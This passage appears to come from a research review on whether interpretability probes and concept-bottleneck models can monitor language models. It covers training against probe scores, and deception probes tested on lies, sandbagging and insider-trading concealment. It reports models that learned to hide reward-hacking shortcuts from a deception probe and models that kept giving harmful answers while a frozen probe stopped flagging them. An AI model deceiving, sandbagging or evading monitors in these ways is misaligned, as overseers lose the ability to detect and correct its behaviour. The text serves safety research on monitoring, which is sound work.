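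Each concept has its own vector, but the vectors can't all be linearly independent, because Steerling's activations have 4,096 entries and there are more than eight times as many labelled concepts. Many different combinations of scores would therefore give exactly the same k. The training losses have to make the model produce a combination that matches the labels.

### The losses behind the split

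The concept loss compares the scores with the labels. Because the labels apply to whole chunks, Guide Labs combines a concept's scores s₁, s₂, … at the chunk's tokens into one probability,

1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)…,

which would be the chance of at least one success if the scores were independent probabilities. For scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, it is 0.93. The aim is to let the model find the relevant token by itself. But in a chunk of 150 tokens, a score of only 0.02 at every token also gives a probability of 0.95. A model can therefore satisfy the chunk's label without giving any token a high score, which would be a problem for a monitor that watches individual tokens.

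The reconstruction loss trains u to match what remains of h after subtracting the vectors of the correct labels. If u matched this remainder exactly and the concept scores were right, the residual would be zero. The independence loss penalises covariance between the entries of u and k, which discourages u from duplicating k.

The independence loss is weaker than Sun and colleagues' adversary because it compares u with the summed vector k rather than with each concept's score. Suppose two concepts have the same vector, and u rises with one score and falls equally with the other. The covariances cancel and the loss can be zero, although u contains information about both concepts. Such effects can cancel in many ways because there are so many more concepts than vector entries.

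Dropout also encourages the model to use the concepts. It randomly removes part of the residual during training, so a model that relied on the residual for its predictions would make more errors. The dropout rate was 10% during the main training run of 1.2 trillion tokens and 30% during a final stage of 150 billion tokens.

Guide Labs also used teacher forcing, which replaces k with the sum of the vectors for the correct labels. It always did this at first, when the model's scores were unreliable, and then reduced the share to half. In a trial with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, reducing the share to zero during the main run didn't hurt language performance but weakened the link between concepts and words. To measure that link, Guide Labs had a language model rate from 1 to 5 how well each concept's name matched the tokens its vector promotes most. The average rating was about 3.7 when teacher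 forcing stayed at half and 2.6 when it fell to zero.

In the final stage, the company reduced teacher forcing to zero, because no correct labels are available when people use the model. Steerling's average rating was still 3.77 afterwards. But the known and discovered parts had become more entangled late in the main run, as masking increased and teacher forcing declined, and a revised independence loss only partly reversed this. The architecture stayed the same, so the separation depends on continued pressure during training.

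### Scaling and cost

To measure how the module affects performance, Guide Labs trained next-token and diffusion models of different sizes, with and without it. The company concluded that the module causes a small performance penalty that stays fixed as compute increases. If so, larger developers could adopt it with little loss of performance. The module's share of parameters does shrink as models grow, from about 89% in a model with ten million parameters to 4% in Steerling.

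The evidence for a fixed offset is weaker. The concept models in the fits covered a 31-fold range of compute, and Steerling used about 250 times more compute than the largest of them. In the fits for next-token models, adding the module lowered the estimated loss at unlimited compute from 1.86 to 1.19 nats, which would mean that a constrained model eventually predicts text much better than an unconstrained one. More likely, the large concept library raised the smallest models' loss and made the improvement with scale look too steep, a bias that Guide Labs acknowledges. Steerling's loss was 2.72 nats, compared with a predicted 2.61.

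Steerling averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, while six other open models of similar size, trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute, averaged 57.8%. This supports the company's description of Steerling as within about 10% of its peers. Steerling scored higher than Llama 2 7B (48.2%) but much lower than OLMo 2 7B (67.3%). Because these models also differ in their data and training methods, the comparison can't isolate how much the concept module lowers performance. Comparing Steerling with an ordinary eight-billion-parameter model trained on the same data would give a much better estimate.

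Guide Labs also reports that all four of its concept metrics improved with compute: the concept loss, the independence loss, the rating of the concepts' favoured tokens, and the share of the logits that comes from k and u instead of r. The fits explained 50% to 73% of the variation, so the trend is noisy but fairly consistent.

The concept loss is hard to interpret because nearly every label is absent from any given chunk. Steerling's concept loss was 0.002, presumably averaged over labels. The annotator assigned about eight labels per chunk, so a model that ignored the text and gave each of the 33,732 concepts a probability of 8/33,732 would have an average loss of about 0.0022. Predicting each concept's actual frequency instead would lower the loss further. Dingeto's heads had a similar problem when they learned to predict "absent" for almost every word. An AUROC for each concept would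 be more informative, especially for the eight alignment labels, which hardly affect an average over the whole library.

### What the sum guarantees

The residual r is defined as h − k − u, so k, u and r always add up to h, whatever the concept scores are. Guide Labs' *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* describes the module as a bottleneck that "forces every prediction through human-interpretable concepts", but this isn't true of the architecture alone when the residual is included.

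Suppose the model in the earlier example gave "investing" and "risk" scores of zero. The known part would vanish, but the residual would grow from (0.7, 0.6) to (2.5, 2.5). Its contribution to "shares" would rise from 1.00 to 3.75, and the logit would still be 4. Completely wrong concepts would also leave the logit unchanged. Someone could apply the same split to any language model, using arbitrary vectors and calling the remainder a residual, and the arithmetic would still be exact.

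The guarantee would hold if Guide Labs removed the residual, but removing it in a trial made the model much worse. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test where guessing gives 25%, was 31% without the residual and 36% with it. Even without the residual, predictions would pass through the discovered concepts as well as the labelled ones, and people would have to work out what the discovered ones mean.

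So the useful constraint comes from the losses and dropout, and its strength has to be measured. Guide Labs reports that concepts account for 87.6% of the logits in Steerling. This figure combines labelled and discovered concepts, so it doesn't show how much the labelled ones contribute. It also adds up absolute values. If labelled concepts contributed 10 to a logit, discovered concepts −9 and the residual 1, the concepts' share would be 19/20, or 95%, even though the residual provided half of the final logit of 2.

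### Leakage

The opposite problem, called leakage, is that a labelled concept can have too much influence because its score carries more information than its name suggests. Guide Labs gives the example of a "sports" concept that also carries information about gender. Suppose its score is 0.9 for men's sport and 0.8 for women's sport. Both scores correctly indicate sport, but if a later layer multiplies the score by 50, the 0.1 difference can become a shift of 5 in the log-odds of "he" over "she", which the explanation would attribute to sport.

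Anita Mahinpei and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that concept scores do carry such extra information, and that the obvious remedies don't fully remove it. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Andrei Margeloiu and colleagues (2021) traced concept scores back to the input image and found that the scores didn't depend on meaningful parts of it, so a score can match its label in testing and still be a poor explanation.

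The concept labels used in training can themselves cause leakage. For a separate text classifier, Sun and colleagues had ChatGPT suggest concepts for each class and used a sentence-embedding model to score how well each text matched them. They then set the training score to zero whenever the concept and the text belonged to different classes. This raised accuracy by about 3.5 percentage points, to roughly the level of ordinary models. But a negative review would get a training score of zero for "amazing flavors" even if it praised the food. The training scores therefore partly encode the correct class, which may explain some of the gain.

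An experiment by Sun and colleagues gives a rough idea of how well such a concept matches its name. They removed the concept "overpriced" from a classifier of Yelp reviews, which changed its predictions for 2,726 test reviews from negative to positive. A separate language model judged that 79% of these reviews complained about the price. In the other 564, the concept may have been carrying other reasons for a negative rating, although the language model could also have missed some complaints.

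Even when all the information passed to a model's later layers goes through concept scores, those scores can carry information that their names don't describe. In *Concept Layers*, Bidusa and Markovitch (2025) reduced the 384-entry activations of a small text model to similarity scores for 100 named concepts, rebuilt the activations from those scores and retrained the later layers. Accuracy on AG News was 91.8%, compared with 91.6% for the original model. But 100 continuous scores can hold a lot of information whatever their names are, so this accuracy doesn't show that the names describe what the later layers use.

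Training with a narrow bottleneck strongly pushes the model to encode information in the labelled scores beyond what the labels describe. Adding a residual or a discovered part reduces that pressure, but makes it easier for the model to predict without relying on those scores.

### Do the labelled concepts drive decisions?

In the forum post *Steerling-8B*, the LessWrong user simulus objected that training activations to match labels could make the model look interpretable without the concepts having any causal effect on its decisions. They called this an example of "The Most Forbidden Technique", a name for training a model on the signals that people use to monitor it. The comparison is only partly right, because the concept loss rewards scores that match the labels. The model therefore doesn't benefit from giving a harmful text a low score, whereas it would under a probe penalty.

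The worry about causal effects is more serious. The concept loss depends on the scores but not on the concept vectors, so if every labelled vector were zero, the scores could still be perfectly accurate while k contributed nothing. All the labelled concepts would then be linearly readable without affecting the output.

Guide Labs' *Steering Interpretable Language Models* criticises ordinary probes because they can detect information without confirming that the model uses it. In the company's Steerling model, the concept vectors are part of the calculation that produces each token. The best evidence that these vectors are meaningful is the rating of the tokens they favour, which was already 3.73 out of 5 before the final stage of training. No loss in the main run directly trained a concept's vector to favour words related to its name. But the rating depends on a vector's direction, not its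 length, so it doesn't measure how strongly the concept affects the output.

Steering gives some evidence that the concepts causally affect the model's output. Guide Labs added the vectors of 72 randomly chosen concepts to the model's activations, and a language model scored the resulting text from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept and for quality. After the main training run, steering produced the concept more strongly than a written prompt did, but the text scored lower on quality (0.97 versus 1.59). About a third of the concepts did not become active at any steering strength, which Guide Labs links to less common concepts.

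The company then trained the model to respond to added vectors, which raised the concept score from 1.07 to 1.25 and quality from 0.97 to 1.06. The improvement is useful for control, but it is weaker evidence about how the model works without added vectors, because a model can learn to respond to an added vector that it doesn't normally use to choose what to write. A random sample of 72 concepts has less than a 2% chance of including any of the eight alignment labels.

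Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) reports a test more directly related to safety. The company suppressed concepts that were active during harmful output and copied in the pattern of concept scores from the response "I cannot help with that". On harmful prompts from the WildGuard dataset, the rate of harmful output fell from 80% to 29%. Overwriting the scores clearly changes what the model writes, but this doesn't show that the model's own scores can distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones, because copying the pattern of a refusal would probably produce refusals on harmless prompts too. The company says it has only begun to test how reliable the method is.

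A more direct test would remove labelled concepts that seem to support a particular output, hold the residual fixed, and compare the effect with that of removing the same number of random ones. Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor (2026), in *Gated Concept Adapters*, used this kind of comparison on models that classify text through small sets of concepts read from several layers. They found that the models relied on the selected concepts and detected toxic text about as well as an unconstrained model. However, the concepts had no labels in training and were named only afterwards. Ranjbar and colleagues also caution that the test doesn't prove that each concept has a clean meaning or accounts for the whole decision.

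Even a successful test of this kind in Steerling would cover only the last step of the computation, because the concept module reads the activation after all 32 layers. By then, the activation may reflect a lie only through which words the lie makes more likely, as in the earlier example of the deleted file. The module could split that activation into concepts correctly without any of them representing the lie, so a monitor would still need to read earlier layers.

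## Experiments that train a model on a probe's score

Developers use decodability supervision and Steerling's concept loss to make concepts readable, but they use a probe penalty to change behaviour. They want the model to stop being harmful or dishonest, and they treat a low probe score as a sign that it has. Any change in readability is a side effect. If training erases the difference between the activations for harmful and harmless text, developers lose the monitor and may still have a harmful model. If the difference survives, they may get a better-behaved model that people can still check.

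### A penalty on the model's own answers

The most detailed test is *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, from September 2026. For harmfulness, the researchers used two models that answer dangerous requests. Mistral 7B Instruct was never trained to refuse, and the researchers removed Llama 3 8B Instruct's refusals by erasing the directions in the model that produced them. For dishonesty, they used Qwen3-14B, which writes out its reasoning before it answers.

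Each training step used 16 prompts, half of them chosen to bring out the unwanted behaviour. The model wrote its own answers, and the probe scored every token in them. Training then changed a small set of added weights to lower

L = average of max(0, 1 + z) + β·KL,

where z is the probe's score for a token. The KL term compares the next-token probabilities of the original and trained models on ordinary, harmless conversations. Its weight, β, was 4 or 16 depending on the model. This term discourages the model from satisfying the probe by forgetting how to write, but it leaves answers to harmful requests free to change. Training was short, with 50 steps for harmfulness and 30 for dishonesty.

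The researchers tried several detectors, ranging from a single linear probe to a set of 16 non-linear probes, which they call a polytope, that flags a token if any of the 16 does. They also varied whether the detector stayed frozen during training or was updated after every step, either from its current weights or from scratch. To update it, they ran the same labelled texts through the changed model and fitted the detector to the new activations.

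### Frozen and updated probes

With frozen detectors, the probe loss fell to zero, but the models kept answering harmful requests. Their scores stayed above 0.40 on StrongREJECT, which uses an automated judge to rate from 0 to 1 how much an answer helps with a harmful request. Updated detectors worked much better. The table gives scores on 40 harmful prompts that were not used in training or in choosing when to stop.

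| Training | Mistral | Llama without refusals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Frozen linear probe | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Updated linear probe | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| Frozen polytope | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Updated polytope | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Preference training on 750 pairs | 0.15 | 0.52 |

The last row is direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard method that trains the model to favour the better of two answers to the same prompt. Retraining the probe from scratch after each step gave broadly similar results to updating it, so the important thing seems to be refitting the probe as the model changes.

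In the two-entry example near the start, a penalty moved only the harmful activations and shrank the gap between the classes. Training real models against a frozen linear probe was less damaging. It moved the activations for harmful and benign text in the same direction, until the harmful ones crossed the cut-off. The probe no longer flagged harmful text, but the two classes remained separable.

A one-dimensional example shows why updating the probe helps. Suppose the probe's score is z = h, with harmful text at 2 and benign text at −2. The penalty is 1 + 2 = 3 for a harmful token and zero for a benign one. If training moves every activation down by 3, harmful text is at −1 and the penalty from a frozen probe falls to zero. An updated probe puts its cut-off halfway between the classes again, so z becomes h + 3, harmful text scores 2 and the penalty is 3 again.

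Merging the two classes would not bring the penalty to zero either, as long as the updated probe treats both alike. The probe would then have to give every token a score of 0, which carries a penalty of 1 per token. The penalty reaches zero if the classes stay separate and the model writes text that falls on the benign side. Training with an updated probe can therefore favor keeping the concept readable, though this argument doesn't guarantee that outcome.

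The exact form of the penalty mattered little. On Mistral, the researchers also tried a logistic loss, whose gradient never quite reaches zero, and got very similar combinations of safety and ability.

### What the safer models wrote

A model can get a low harmfulness score without learning to refuse. Explicit refusals made up at most 1% of the answers from the selected models trained with updated detectors. Many answers changed the subject to something innocent, and others looked like compliance but contained nothing usable. When asked how to make a bomb, the trained Llama described a "bomb" as a very tasty dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas.

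A large share of the answers, especially from Mistral, were disrupted text, such as one sentence repeated many times or a numbered list with empty items. StrongREJECT gives nonsense a low score because it is unhelpful, so the figures in the table overstate how much the models learned about responding well to harmful requests. This weakness is predictable, because the penalty specifies only what an answer should not be. The damage on ordinary tasks was limited. The researchers chose versions of each model that kept at least 95% of its original average on tests of knowledge, arithmetic and following instructions, and these versions refused at most 6% of safe requests.

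When the researchers tried to erase the refusal directions from the models trained with updated detectors, harmfulness changed by between −0.03 and +0.07, whereas the same procedure raised it from 0.09 to 0.76 in ordinary Llama 3 8B Instruct. The probe-trained models hardly ever refused, so the procedure had little to remove. But further training on 400 harmless conversations raised the polytope-trained Llama's harmfulness from 0.09 to 0.83, while the ordinary version stayed at about 0.12. The researchers suspect that later training easily overrides such a small update to the weights. A developer would probably have to apply the penalty after all other training, or repeat it.

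### Honesty under pressure

The results for honesty are more encouraging, because the answers stayed coherent. The researchers tested Qwen on 100 prompts from MASK, a benchmark that establishes what a model believes and then pressures it to say otherwise. The share of answers that didn't contradict the model's belief rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with an updated linear probe, 0.70 with the non-linear polytope and 0.75 with a set of linear probes.

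One prompt asked for an article proving that *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed. The original model invented whistleblowers and a declassified memo. After training with the polytope, it replied that the animal was real and that no credible evidence suggested otherwise. (It also gave the wrong date for a famous skeleton, but MASK scores honesty, not accuracy.)

With 100 prompts, each score has a standard error of about 0.05, so the larger gains are unlikely to be due to chance. New prompts would probably show somewhat smaller gains, though, because the researchers tested the model throughout training and selected the step with the best MASK score among those that preserved its other abilities. The harmfulness table doesn't have this problem, because the researchers selected on one benchmark and tested on another.

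### Whether a new probe can still read the concept

To check readability, the researchers fitted a new linear probe to each selected model and tested it on 250 held-out examples of each class. At the best layer, its AUROC was 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness (0.88 and 0.89 in the original models) and 0.98 to 0.99 for dishonesty (0.99 in the original models). Harmfulness also stayed readable at most other layers, although it became harder to read at some later ones when the probe used in training had started from scratch after every step.

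The frozen detectors did no more damage to readability. Refit probes scored between 0.85 and 0.90 on those models as well, although the models were still harmful. Readability does not show whether the penalty improved behaviour, so a developer has to test both.

An appendix reports how well the refit probes did on other data, with 100 examples of each class. Each cell gives the AUROC for the original model, then for the model trained against the updated linear probe, then for the model trained against the updated polytope.

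| Test data | Mistral, harmfulness | Llama, harmfulness | Qwen, dishonesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts used in the penalty training | 0.97, 0.96, 0.91 | 0.98, 0.97, 1.00 | 1.00, 0.99, 1.00 |
| Benchmarks used to measure behaviour | 0.96, 0.96, 0.97 | 0.96, 0.97, 0.96 | 0.73, 0.72, 0.69 |
| A further dataset | 0.98, 0.99, 0.97 | 0.95, 0.93, 0.94 | 1.00, 1.00, 0.99 |

Penalty training changed most of these figures very little. The largest drop was 0.06, on Mistral. The harmfulness scores are higher here than on the data the probes came from, probably because these datasets contrast more obvious cases.

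The 0.73 for MASK is the most important number here. The researchers fitted the dishonesty probe to cases where someone had instructed a model to deceive. The probe makes almost no mistakes on other instructed lies or on lies from a persuasion game in the same collection. But it does much worse on MASK, where a model gives way to pressure, even before the penalty training. That training did little harm to monitoring on MASK, but the probe already worked poorly there.

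Training on the probe's score made the model tell fewer of these lies, which is odd because the probe detected them poorly. Perhaps the model learned from the instructed cases to lie less in general, even though the probe's direction did not generalize to these lies. If so, a probe can be useful for training in situations where it would be a poor monitor.

The main readability test is also limited because it checks whether the trained model's activations separate harmful from benign texts in a fixed, labelled collection. An overseer needs to know whether the model is being harmful or dishonest in its own new answers, and success on the test may not carry over to them. In one example from *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, the trained Llama answered a dangerous request with a dessert recipe, and a refit probe gave its highest scores to the word "bomb". The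 researchers take this as a sign that the harmful concept is still detectable. But the high scores would also be a false alarm, since the recipe was harmless, and they suggest that the probe responds partly to dangerous-sounding words.

### Letting a probe choose the better answer

A probe can also influence training without appearing in the loss. Wehner and Fritz (2025, *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*) compared this approach with putting the probe's score in the loss, using Gemma-3-1B, a small model without safety training. They had the model reply to abusive online comments and used a separate text classifier to label the toxic replies. They fitted each probe to 500 replies, using activations averaged over each reply's tokens.

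In one set of runs, they trained the model to imitate toxic comments and added a frozen probe's estimate of toxicity to the loss. In the other, they used DPO. The model wrote five replies to each of 10,000 comments, and they used the probe's scores to label the least toxic reply as the better one and the most toxic as the worse one. For comparison, they also chose the replies with the text classifier. Afterwards, they fitted new probes to each trained model.

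| Training | Toxic replies | AUROC of refit probes |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation, no penalty | 38% | 0.958 |
| Imitation, penalty from one probe | 35% | 0.973 |
| Imitation, penalty from ten probes | 35% | 0.957 |
| DPO, classifier picks | 11% | 0.770 |
| DPO, one probe picks | 14% | 0.926 |
| DPO, average of ten probes picks | 15% | 0.992 |

The original model's replies were toxic 22% to 23% of the time. The penalty made almost no difference to behaviour. Each toxicity rate comes from 100 replies, so the fall from 38% to 35% is a difference of three replies. This small effect agrees with the poor results for frozen probes on the larger models. DPO reduced toxicity by a third or more, whichever judge picked the answers.

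Surprisingly, toxicity was hardest to read in the classifier-trained model, which had never trained on a probe. Wehner and Fritz suggest that when a probe picks the answers, training encourages the model to keep the features that the probe reads, because they distinguish the better answer from the worse one. This is plausible but incomplete, since a model trained on the classifier's choices also has to distinguish better answers from worse ones. The classifier-trained model also wrote the fewest toxic replies, which may explain the result by leaving fewer positive examples for fitting a new probe. Wehner and Fritz ran each condition once and describe their results as noisy, so the gap between 0.770 and 0.992 needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

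They also suggest why penalties change the AUROC so little. Training lowers the scores of toxic and non-toxic replies alike, so their order, which is all the AUROC measures, stays much the same. A monitor with a fixed cut-off could stop flagging replies altogether while its AUROC stayed above 0.9, though choosing a new cut-off would fix much of the problem.

Their ten toxicity probes, all fitted to the same model before any training, had an average cosine of only 0.25 with one another, an angle of about 76 degrees. In a space with so many dimensions, quite different weights can give similar answers. In another result from the September paper, the updated probe's weights turned by as much as 90 degrees during training. Part of that turn may reflect this freedom in the choice of weights rather than a change in the model.

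### Probe scores as rewards

In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, receives a reward for each, and becomes more likely to write the ones that earned more than average. The change to the weights from one answer is proportional to

(reward − average reward) × gradient of log p(answer).

A developer can subtract a probe's score from the reward. The score then affects only the number in the first bracket. In the September paper's method, training calculates how each weight affects the activation and pushes the activation across the line. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden*, a research review from July 2026, calls the first method indirect pressure and the second direct pressure. Indirect pressure makes some answers more likely and others less likely, but doesn't directly teach the model to represent the same answer differently. Activations can still change as a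 by-product of learning to write different answers.

In *The Obfuscation Atlas*, Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues (2026) trained models on coding problems that rewarded a deceptive shortcut, with a penalty based on a deception probe's score. Some models became honest, and others learned to conceal the shortcut. Honesty was more likely with a stronger penalty and a stronger KL term, which ties the model to its original behaviour. Wehner and Fritz note that Cundy and Gleave (2025) found similarly mixed results when they used lie detectors in preference training.

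Drift also occurred in the same project under ordinary reinforcement learning. According to the July review, Taufeeque and colleagues trained models on the coding problems without a probe penalty, and the models came to treat the shortcut as acceptable. The AUROC of general deception probes for detecting the shortcut fell from about 0.99 to between 0.38 and 0.66. A new probe fitted to examples from the coding task still scored 1.00, so the shortcut remained perfectly readable, but no longer along the direction for deception. An overseer without labelled examples of the shortcut would have missed much of it. Adding a probe penalty did not increase the drift.

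The review also describes how Prasad and colleagues (2026) used probes as rewards to reduce hallucinations. They ran the probes on a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the trained model's answers, so changes in the trained model's activations could not affect the reward. When probes also flagged doubtful claims for correction, the trained model was 58% less likely to hallucinate. The probes still worked as monitors on the trained model. In another study the review mentions, a penalty from a probe with only about 80% accuracy eliminated cheating on programming problems in every run, although a minority of runs showed signs of evasion.

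The review suggests that the result depends largely on whether the model can easily earn its reward honestly. A model can fairly easily learn to state what it knows and otherwise admit ignorance. If the reward requires the behaviour that the probe detects, the model is more likely to learn to hide that behaviour from the probe.

### The dispute over the "most forbidden technique"

In March 2025, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *The Most Forbidden Technique* that developers should train a model only on its final output, and never on the methods people use to find out how it reached that output. This would rule out training on a probe's score. He reasoned that overseers use those methods to discover misbehaviour, and that a model trained on them will learn to defeat them. Eliezer Yudkowsky had made the same point in 2022: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability."

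The argument became more pressing when the company Goodfire began promoting interpretability as a way to guide training. Its *Intentional design* describes current training as an expensive process of guessing and checking. Critics objected that Goodfire might sell AI developers a method that ruins the developers' safety tools. Neel Nanda (2026) replied in *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals in training* that nobody yet knows whether such a method would do that.

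He argues that the research is worth doing because some goals are easier to express through a model's internals than through its output, such as doing the right thing for the right reason, or behaving well for some reason other than being watched. All training uses an imperfect stand-in for what the developer wants, and he sees no basic reason why using output should be acceptable and using internals forbidden. He also thinks that, because gradient descent tends to take the easiest route, a probe only has to be harder to beat than the good behaviour is to learn.

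The objection Nanda takes most seriously is that interpretability should serve as a test set, with probes kept out of training so that a low score remains informative. One critic in the comments argued that if developers train on behaviour, overseers can still check the model's written reasoning, and if developers train on that too, overseers can check its activations. Once developers also train on the activations, overseers have nothing left to check. Nanda replied that there are several ways to examine a model's internals. Non-linear probes may still work if linear ones fail, and a probe for one concept may still work after training on another. He also doubts that the test set is worth much yet, since he doesn't trust any existing lie detector.

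Steven Byrnes (2026), in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, takes a position between them. He agrees with Mowshowitz about the straightforward approach for language models, but thinks a different design might avoid the problem if the reward could change a system's desires without directly changing the beliefs that the interpretability tool reads. He compares this to a person's compassion, which depends on what they believe about a friend's suffering but does not directly change that belief. He later added that such a system could still learn to repeat a deception that happened to go unnoticed, so he considers the idea worth studying but not a solution.

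The frozen-probe results are good evidence for Mowshowitz's prediction about the tool used in training. The penalty reached zero and the old probe stopped flagging harmful answers, even though the models still gave them. A developer with no other check would have concluded that training had worked. But his rule also rests on the assumption that training on outputs leaves the monitoring tools in better condition, and two results count against this. In the toxicity experiment, training on a text classifier's choices reduced readability more than training on a probe's. In the coding experiment, general deception probes got worse under ordinary reinforcement learning. Developers therefore need to recheck probes whether or not they use them in training.

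Nanda correctly guessed that training a model on a frozen probe's score would leave the concept readable to a new probe. He was more worried about refitting the probe regularly during training, which he thought would probably produce models that no probe could read. But the September paper refitted its probes after every step, and the probes refitted at the end worked nearly as well as before.

That doesn't settle the matter, because Nanda said in the comments that repeated refitting will "eventually" break the ability to probe, and 50 steps on a small set of added weights is very little training. There were slight signs of the effect he feared. The largest fall in the main readability test, from 0.88 to 0.84 on Mistral, came from a polytope that the researchers refitted from scratch each time. A much longer run, on a task where honesty lowers the model's reward, would be a far better test.

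Nanda expected that using internals in training would be too much trouble for leading developers to adopt soon, but other commenters thought someone could add a probe to the reward in a few days. One argued that developers will use anything that helps unless researchers have already shown that it causes concealment, which puts the burden of proof on the wrong side. Nanda also pointed out that reward models, which score answers in standard training, have often been little more than a linear probe on a model's last layer. On that view, developers have trained on something like a probe for years without obvious damage to interpretability, although the probe was usually in a separate model.

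*The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* replaces Mowshowitz's rule with a weaker one, which it credits to Daniel Kokotajlo. Developers may train on some measures of good behaviour if they reserve others that are not closely related to the ones used in training. The evidence supports this rule better than a complete ban, but it is hard to say how different the reserved measures must be. The ten toxicity probes had quite different weights, yet they all came from the same kind of data and would all miss anything the labels missed. The refit probes in the September paper are even more closely related to the probes used in training, because the researchers fitted both to the same labelled texts. The refit probes can show that a concept is still readable in those texts, but both sets could miss a lie unlike any of the labelled ones.

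## Tests of monitoring: whether readable concepts are easier to watch

The probe penalty left dishonesty about as readable as before, but the probe had never been good at detecting when a model lies under pressure. Researchers have tested deception probes much more widely on models not trained to be readable. These tests give a baseline and help show whether a probe's failures come from the model or from the examples used to fit the probe.

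### The standard deception probe

The best-known deception probe comes from *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, by Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025). They trained it on activations from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. For each simple fact, such as that the blue whale is the largest mammal, they had the model state it once after being told to pretend to be an honest person and once after being told to pretend to be a deceptive one. The probe uses the activations to classify which instruction the model received. The researchers left out the last five tokens of each statement so that the probe couldn't rely on whether the finished statement was true.

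The probe also worked in richer scenarios, such as ones where a model conceals insider trading or deliberately does badly on a safety test (sandbagging). *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gives the probe's AUROC in these scenarios as above 0.96. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) cites an AUROC above 0.998 for a comparison with ordinary control replies. With a cut-off that flagged 1% of the control replies, the probe missed 4% of the deceptive replies in one dataset.

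### One real alarm in a hundred

The value of a monitor that catches 96% of lies with a 1% false-alarm rate depends on how common lies are. If a model writes a million replies and one in 10,000 is deceptive, the monitor would catch about 96 of the 100 deceptive replies but also flag about 10,000 honest ones.

| | Deceptive replies | Honest replies |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 999,900 |
| Flagged | 96 | 9,999 |

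Only 96 of the 10,095 alarms are real, or about 1%. Catching every lie would barely change this, since 100 of 10,099 alarms would then be real. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise the share to about 9%. How well a monitor for rare deception works therefore depends mostly on the few honest replies with the highest scores, and the AUROC gives very little information about those. Measuring such low rates takes a lot of data. In a test with 1,000 honest replies, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% produces one false alarm on average, which is too few for a reliable estimate.

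A probe with these error rates is still useful as a first filter. It reduces a million replies to about 10,000, which a slower monitor or a person can check. *Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) cites two projects that save computation by using a probe first and passing uncertain cases to a separate language model. The probe is also more useful when deception is common. If a model lies in one reply in ten during a safety test, the probe flags about 10.5% of its replies instead of 1%, and an overseer would notice the difference without knowing which alarms are real.

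### Other kinds of lies

The standard probe does much worse on some other tests. Natarajan and colleagues fitted it to Gemma 2 9B, a smaller model from Google, and tested it on ten deception datasets. The AUROC was 0.984 on a game in which the model has to convince the user of something false, but 0.518 on sandbagging and 0.374 on one part of MASK, the benchmark that puts models under pressure to lie. An AUROC below 0.5 means the probe tends to score honest replies as more deceptive than lies.

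Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, found even larger failures with Mistral Small 3.1, a 24-billion-parameter model. Their training examples included 1,000 from DolusChat, which pairs truthful and dishonest replies. They tested the probes on four datasets from Liars' Bench, a benchmark of lies that models wrote. For comparison, they fitted a probe on half of each test dataset and tested it on the other half. The table gives AUROCs for a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

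| What the model lies about | Probe fitted on other lies | Probe fitted on the same dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Its own identity, when told to | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Whether it knows the user's gender, a secret it was told to keep | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Answers to multiple-choice questions on dangerous topics | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Whether it knows how to do something dangerous | 0.13 | 0.95 |

The two columns aren't fully comparable because the probes in the second column read activations from a follow-up question about whether the last reply was deceptive. But the choice of activations doesn't explain the gap, since probes fitted on other lies averaged only 0.41 on those same activations.

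Choosing a different layer doesn't solve the problem either. On the multiple-choice lies, the transferred probe reached 0.64 at an earlier layer, but that layer was worse for lies about identity and gender. A developer without labelled examples of the kind of lie they want to detect wouldn't know which layer to choose.

An AUROC of 0.13 is far below the 0.5 expected by chance, so the probe's errors are consistent rather than random. Moustafa and colleagues suggest that the model represents a simple fabrication in the reverse of the way it represents a false denial under safety pressure. But the probe may be detecting something other than lying, such as obedience. A model that denies dangerous knowledge is doing roughly what its safety training encourages, so a probe that detects obedience would score the denial as honest.

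### Obedience mistaken for honesty

There is good evidence that many deception probes detect obedience. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 replies from three models. Each model answered questions once as a normal assistant and once in the role of someone who rejects basic facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. The researchers counted a reply as a lie if it contradicted the model's answer as a normal assistant, even if it suited the role.

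A probe can do well on these replies by detecting the role-play instruction, since every false reply came with one. The researchers therefore also placed both the true and the false reply after the same instruction. In another test, they gave the model a sum and told it to put the answer in square brackets. The correct answer broke this rule by using round brackets, while the wrong answer obeyed it. In the table, which covers Llama 3.3 70B, an AUROC of 1 means that every true reply scored as more honest than every false one.

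| How the researchers fitted the probe | Separate instructions | Same instruction | Wrong answer follows the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| "Yes" or "no" to being a helpful AI | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.046 |
| True and false statements, some against instructions | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

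The method in the third row worked very well on Anthropic's sleeper agents but did badly here, which supports the suspicion that those models were unusually easy to read.

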